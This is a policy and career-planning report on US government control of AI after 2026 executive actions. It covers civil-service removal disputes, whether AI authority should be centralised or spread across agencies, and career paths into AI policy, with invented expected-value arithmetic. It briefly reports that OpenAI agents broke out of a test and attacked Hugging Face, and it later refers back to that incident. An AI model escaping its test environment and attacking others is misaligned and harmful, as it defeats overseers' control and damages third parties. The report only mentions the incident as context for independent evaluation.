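The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out a program, and that senior officials who won't carry it out defeat the purpose of an election. The order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. Those are real problems, and an agency that can't remove a bad manager will also struggle to keep good engineers. The order keeps merit hiring and sets aside money for bonuses, and the personnel office's rule bans loyalty tests and political discrimination.

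Kupor says employees may disagree with the president's priorities as long as they don't try to "actively thwart or undermine" them. An official who refuses a lawful order clearly crosses that line, but it is much harder to say whether a testing manager does by asking for three more weeks before a model goes onto a classified network, when the president has ordered agencies to move fast. A manager worried about crossing that line might approve the model sooner than the evidence justified. AFGE (2026), the largest federal employees' union, is also fighting a hiring question that asked applicants how they would advance one of Trump's orders. A judge blocked the question in September as a likely violation of the First Amendment.

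The president has also claimed a constitutional power to fire some career officials regardless of the statutes that protect them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission decided in summer 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to remove "subordinates". *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first test of how far down the ranks this power reaches. Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, sued after the administration fired her. The judge relied on an 1886 precedent to rule that Congress may still protect lower-ranking officers.

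Other courts have also been skeptical. In October a New York judge found that firings on constitutional grounds alone violated civil service law and the separation of powers, and another judge has since let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). The Supreme Court may well have to settle this.

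If the courts side with the president, Congress could make an AI safety official easier to fire by giving that official real legal power. The Constitution treats someone as an officer, not an ordinary employee, if the person exercises "significant authority" under the law. Comans supervised about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion, but Baker and colleagues still found it a close question whether Comans was an officer, because the answer depends on whether a law or regulation gives the official decisions to make. An AI official with the power to block a release would probably count as an officer, while an evaluator who only gives advice probably wouldn't.

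The appeals board is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. The president can now remove its members at will, the administration has moved the lawyers who draft its decisions into Schedule Policy/Career, and the board has ruled that it can't hear constitutional removals of officers. An official in this position might need years and a private lawyer to get an answer, so a good outside job offer is worth more to a dissenter than a right of appeal.

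### Spreading power or keeping one line of command

Leicht expects the government to take more control of AI whatever its critics want, because the security risks are real, officials have strong reasons to act, and AI depends on large data centers and investors that a government can influence. In Leicht's account, officials overreach after each scare, retreat partway when people complain, and keep some of the new power. Formal authority may hardly matter, since an agency that sees models first can delay one by taking longer over its tests.

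Leicht would therefore try to spread the new powers in three directions:

- Within the executive branch, civilian agencies such as CAISI would keep a real role beside the intelligence agencies, because Congress and the public can watch them more easily.
- Between branches, Congress would quickly pass a modest law such as the FRONTIER Act. Waiting for a better one is risky, because laws written in a crisis tend to hand more power to the president, as the Patriot Act did after the September 11 attacks.
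- Outside government, independent evaluators would test models and investigate accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined what had gone wrong.

Each of these would give staff more ways to be heard. An evaluator whose manager suppressed a finding could hope that another agency, a committee or an outside group would find the same thing. Leicht also wants better protection for whistleblowers, including those at companies that work with the government, and suggests an accident investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. Leicht admits that none of this would stop a government determined to seize control. The plan relies on many officials not wanting to run AI policy and being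 glad to share the work.

One argument for a single line of command is that it makes clear who is responsible. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that when several people share executive power, they can hide their mistakes and blame one another. The Fable 5 episode, which had no settled rule about who decided, looked a lot like this. Companies also suffer when agencies disagree, as the agencies did over Anthropic.

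Speed is another reason. If a model were helping attackers shut down hospitals, a committee of agencies with equal votes might take days to agree on a response that one official could order in an hour. Sharing power also makes secrets harder to protect, because each additional office with access to a model's weights or its dangerous test results is another place spies could steal them from. Supporters of a military-style chain of command, including Aschenbrenner, think these dangers will grow as models become more capable.

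The choice between a divided system and a unified one depends largely on which failure seems worse. A divided system is more likely to act late or inconsistently, while a unified one is more likely to make a serious mistake that nobody inside can correct. The Franck Report and the reactor cooling dispute both point to the second danger, because people inside the government knew about a problem and the officials in charge had little reason to listen. But those cases are famous partly because the dissenters were at least partly right, and historians write much less about advisers whom leaders sensibly ignored.

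The two ideas conflict less if the power to decide and the power to investigate go to different people. One named official could have authority to halt a dangerous model briefly, while CAISI, the NSA, outside evaluators and congressional committees would each have the right to see the evidence and report on it separately. The official could then act quickly without controlling what everyone else knows. Congress would also have to protect the people who write the reports and decide in advance how long a halt could last without its approval.

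## Planning a career when the government's role is uncertain

A person choosing a job in December 2026 can't know whether, by the time they have much influence, the government will mainly buy AI, control its release or run its own project. Two of the main sources of advice, 80,000 Hours and Horizon, want more people with AI expertise to enter government. Horizon also runs fellowships that place them there, so it has a reason to make the case sound urgent.

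### Entering government early

Chances to influence policy can pass in much less time than it takes to get hired. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so only people already in their jobs could influence the outcome. 80,000 Hours points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials turned almost overnight to biosecurity specialists who had built up their knowledge and contacts years earlier. Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry.

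How well a policy works also depends on the government staff who implement it. 80,000 Hours thinks implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ideas. In 2016 and 2018 Congress passed major opioid laws that dealt mainly with prescription drugs, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because illegally made fentanyl had become the larger threat. The June testing order could fail in the same way, since it defines dangerous models only by their cyber abilities. If the main danger came to lie in other abilities, someone in government would have to notice and know how to get the definition changed.

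One person can make a big difference in a small office. Horizon found that some agencies with important tasks under the June directives had at most a handful of AI staff. It wrote that the next six months "may be among the best and most important times" to join. Those six months are now ending, but the opportunity seems to have lasted longer, because the Super Intelligence Force has until about February to settle the government's approach and Democrats will need committee staff when they take over Congress in January.

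An older argument for working in government is that the state may help to develop advanced AI itself. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) predicted that the government would get involved directly or indirectly, because it has more money than any company, unique legal powers and a military that depends on a technological lead. People who already knew how the government worked would then be in a good position to help. This has proved about half right, since officials used their legal powers over AI in 2026 but companies still train the frontier models. The guide also recommended starting in a leading lab if possible and moving to government later, so it makes a better case for joining the government eventually than for starting there.

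### Working somewhere else first

Promotion in government can be very slow. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, though it recommends the civil service to people who are already fairly senior or have strong experience from elsewhere. Its older guide estimated that a federal employee in Washington would spend an average of 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers. That looks high, because the guide also lists about 7,000 of these posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington, which would give about 2%.

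In its guide, 80,000 Hours assumed that a typical entrant to AI policy had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, so 200 people would have to enter to fill 20 senior posts. The other 180 could still do useful work, but 80,000 Hours expected the typical person on this path to have little social impact. It recommended the path because a few people might have an enormous impact.

Even a senior post may turn out to be in the wrong agency, because responsibility for AI can move. In Horizon's June guide, the director of national intelligence's main AI task was to study foreign AI. By October the director, Jay Clayton, was also in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Horizon thinks an AI breakthrough in biology could shift the work again, toward offices that deal with disease outbreaks.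 The best protection is probably to hold a job and also build a reputation that leads officials in several agencies to ask for advice.

Party politics can close off jobs too. For many posts, donating to a candidate can effectively commit a person to one party. A political appointee who starts in 2027 will have two years at most before the next president takes office in January 2029.

People who follow this career advice may also face suspicion because of its source. 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hegseth has accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that Emil Michael has called its ideology dangerous. An applicant with known ties to it might have trouble at the Department of War. From the other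 side, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies.

Government staff can also do harm. They might make AI safety look like one party's cause, reassure the public about a risk that nobody has under control, or block a very useful technology. A bad federal policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. 80,000 Hours has recommended few jobs at the Pentagon, partly because of the potential for harm.

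The older guide favored labs because they had more effect on AI at the time, divided decisions among fewer senior people, and taught their staff more about the technology. It also predicted that lab employees could move into government fairly easily. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Her move doesn't show that an ordinary American engineer could do the same, especially one who would have to sell shares and take a large pay cut.

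Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, warns against choosing a lab too readily. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous company that pays well. He suggests judging a company by its record on hard decisions and writing down in advance what would make you reconsider. In his experience, people who disagree with a company's mission usually last only a couple of years there. Todd's advice is also good for people joining a government office, since staff can just as easily come to share an agency's assumptions.

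Independent evaluators and think tanks offer a third option. METR has no legal power over any lab, but its November report on Anthropic changed several forecasters' minds about how soon AI will automate research. It also needs people. Todd told Qureshi, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, that METR had around 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for only one or two each quarter. Think tanks let junior staff publish and build contacts, and many are open to noncitizens. People also work at them while their party is out of power. But evaluators depend on labs for access, and a think tank's ideas matter only if someone in government takes them up.

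### Skills for every arrangement

Some skills are useful whichever arrangement prevails, although the work changes.

| Skill | Buying | Testing | National laboratories | Orders and shareholdings | State-run project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Checking each new model before use | Measuring dangerous abilities | Comparing a model's predictions with experiments | Explaining what a lab could actually change | Deciding whether training is safe to continue |
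| Security | Approving models for classified networks | Protecting unreleased models | Guarding weights and computers | Judging how dangerous a release is | Protecting the site, staff and weights |
| Procurement | Negotiating with labs | Hiring outside testers | Arranging company partnerships | Writing priority orders | Buying chips and data centers |
| Law | Usage terms and data rights | Confidentiality agreements | Ownership of results | Limits on compulsion and takings | Mergers, compensation and staff rights |
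| Drafting | Contract clauses | Findings that officials can use | Rules for research competitions | The wording of an order | Rules on who may stop a training run |

Some of these skills are more likely to stay useful than others. A procurement specialist who only knows how to negotiate usage terms would have little to do in a state-run project, but one who can also buy a secure data center would be in demand. Drafting is probably the easiest of the five for AI to take over, because models can already write a passable memo. People will still have to know which wording the other agencies will accept.

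Narrower skills can depend on a single form of government involvement. Knowing how to value a stake in a lab matters to AI policy only if the government buys shares. Detailed knowledge of the Defense Production Act's priority ratings is useful mainly for compulsory orders. Experience with large training runs would be extremely valuable in a state-run project but has few direct uses in most agencies today. Gaining that experience carries little career risk, though, because labs also want it.

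Horizon thinks technical and policy jobs are becoming harder to tell apart. An evaluator who can write a clear order, or a lawyer who understands a test result, could move to a new agency more easily than someone with only technical or only policy skills.

### A worked example

Suppose a mid-career engineer without a clearance is choosing among a government testing office, a safety team at a frontier lab and an independent evaluator. Rough arithmetic can show which assumptions drive the choice. For each arrangement, the engineer multiplies three things:

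chance of the arrangement × chance of holding a relevant post × difference the post makes

Adding up the results gives a total for each career. All the numbers in the table are invented. The difference a post makes is scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most one person could plausibly achieve.

| Arrangement when the main decisions come | Chance | Government tester | Lab safety researcher | Independent evaluator |
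|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs decide; government buys and tests by agreement | 50% | 50% × 20 = 10 | 60% × 40 = 24 | 60% × 25 = 15 |
| Government can block releases or give binding orders | 35% | 40% × 60 = 24 | 50% × 30 = 15 | 50% × 40 = 20 |
| State-run project | 15% | 20% × 50 = 10 | 30% × 50 = 15 | 10% × 40 = 4 |
| **Total** | | **14.9** | **19.5** | **15.1** |

For the government tester, the total is:

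0.50 × 10 + 0.35 × 24 + 0.15 × 10 = 14.9

The example leaves out national laboratories and government shareholdings, which could exist alongside any of the three arrangements. It assumes that a government tester matters most when a bad test result can stop a model's release, and that a state-run project would recruit mainly from AI labs.

The lab ranks first mainly because of the guess that a safety researcher makes a difference of 40 when the labs decide. If the figure is 25, the lab's total falls to 15.0 and the three careers are nearly equal. If it is 20, the total falls to 13.5 and the lab ranks last. Someone who thinks safety work mainly helps labs build dangerous systems faster might make the figure negative.

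The political forecast would have to change more to reverse the ranking. The government job would come first only if the chance of binding government powers rose from 35% to more than 55%, with the increase taken from the first row. Raising the chance of a state-run project from 15% to 40% in the same way would still leave the lab ahead. The engineer should therefore spend less time guessing what Washington will do and more time finding out what people in each job get to decide.

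A serving official with a clearance would get a different answer. If the chances of holding a relevant government post were 80%, 80% and 40%, the total for staying in government would be 27.8, well above the engineer's total for the lab.

### Missing evidence on careers

The most important number in the example has the least evidence behind it. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed for its older guide could describe a large benefit from their work, such as saving hundreds of millions of dollars, but the organization couldn't check these stories. The interviewees had also stayed in government and risen, and people who left in frustration might have described the work very differently. 80,000 Hours believed that graduates of top law and policy schools had better chances of promotion but hadn't collected data to test this.

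Some good work would be hard to count in any case. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they more often helped by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a good one, and a policy that was never adopted leaves little record.

The career guides rely on interviews and examples, which can't show how much a policy fellowship adds for people who were already likely to succeed. A better study would compare people who narrowly won a place on a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. After five years, researchers could ask both groups what jobs they held and which decisions they had influenced, then check the answers with colleagues.

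### How soon the important decisions might come

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks there is very little time. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's help.

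Others expect this to take longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Qureshi, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which predates METR's report, gave slightly less than 30% for the same date.

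Several routes into government are slow by comparison. The first two rows of the table are based on the assumption that hiring takes three to six months and a Top Secret clearance takes another six to twelve.

| Route | When useful work could start |
|---|---|
| Unclassified expert post, applying in December 2026 | March to June 2027 |
| Post that needs a Top Secret clearance, applying in December 2026 | September 2027 to June 2028 |
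| Two-year master's degree from fall 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Law degree from fall 2027 | Mid-2030 |
| Five-year doctorate from fall 2027 | Mid-2032 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, many people who apply for classified work now will start too late to prepare for the first superhuman AI researcher. In the worked example, halving the engineer's chances of holding a government post in time would cut the government career's total from 14.9 to about 7.5. If Redwood Research's odds are right, most applicants would have at least a year or two in the job before that AI arrives.

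Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, concludes from the short forecasts that most nontechnical people in AI safety are on paths unlikely to produce results within six to twelve months. He thinks they should instead press the labs or California's government to slow or pause development, and lobby federal officials only after an incident about ten times as severe as the July attack on Hugging Face. On this view, a new career in a federal agency would nearly always take too long to have an effect.

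But the forecasts have changed too much for anyone to base a whole career on one of them. In January 2026, some of the same forecasters expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive around 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change in August, but a sharp change followed in November. These forecasts cover different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a student who chose a three-year law degree in January because superintelligence seemed eight years away would have had good reason to reconsider by November.

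The November forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows AI down. If the government did, people would have more time to build a career and government staff would have more to do. It seems sensible to follow Mowshowitz's rule that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

Todd suggests planning for the years when you personally could do the most, which he thinks means looking five to ten years ahead. He argues that even with a five-year horizon, it is worth spending a year on training that makes you 20% more productive. That is slightly too optimistic if the five years include the training, because four years at 120% produce 4.8 years' worth of work. With one year of training and a total horizon of T years, the gain needed to break even is:

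1 ÷ (T − 1)

A year of training must therefore raise productivity by 20% to make up for the lost work over a six-year period, 50% over three years and 100% over two. Someone entering a new field might well double their usefulness in a year, but an expert taking another general degree probably wouldn't.

### Students, technologists and serving officials

Most students can't do much about decisions made in 2027, so they should plan mainly for the possibility that important choices come later. If those choices are three to five years away, 80,000 Hours suggests shorter or part-time master's degrees instead of long doctorates and law degrees. It also recommends fellowships and jobs in Congress. A doctorate still makes sense for someone who would study model evaluation and publish along the way, because their work would be useful well before they graduate.

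Mid-career technologists have the hardest choice, because they could be useful almost immediately in several places. Someone with significant influence over safety at a lab should probably stay through 2027 unless a specific government post offers more. Someone without that influence could apply for unclassified jobs at CAISI or the Energy Department and start without waiting for a clearance. Working for an independent evaluator is a good alternative for people who can't get a clearance or don't want to give up publishing. Before leaving a lab, an engineer should ask whether it would take them back, because a government office can lose its role in AI within months.

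Serving officials have the most to lose by leaving now. They already have clearances and contacts and know who must approve a decision, advantages that would take a newcomer much of 2027 to acquire. Many would gain influence fastest by learning to test frontier models and then moving to an AI post in their own agency. But officials whose advice no longer reaches anyone would probably do more good at an organization that evaluates AI models or, if they are willing to be identified with a party, on a congressional committee's staff.
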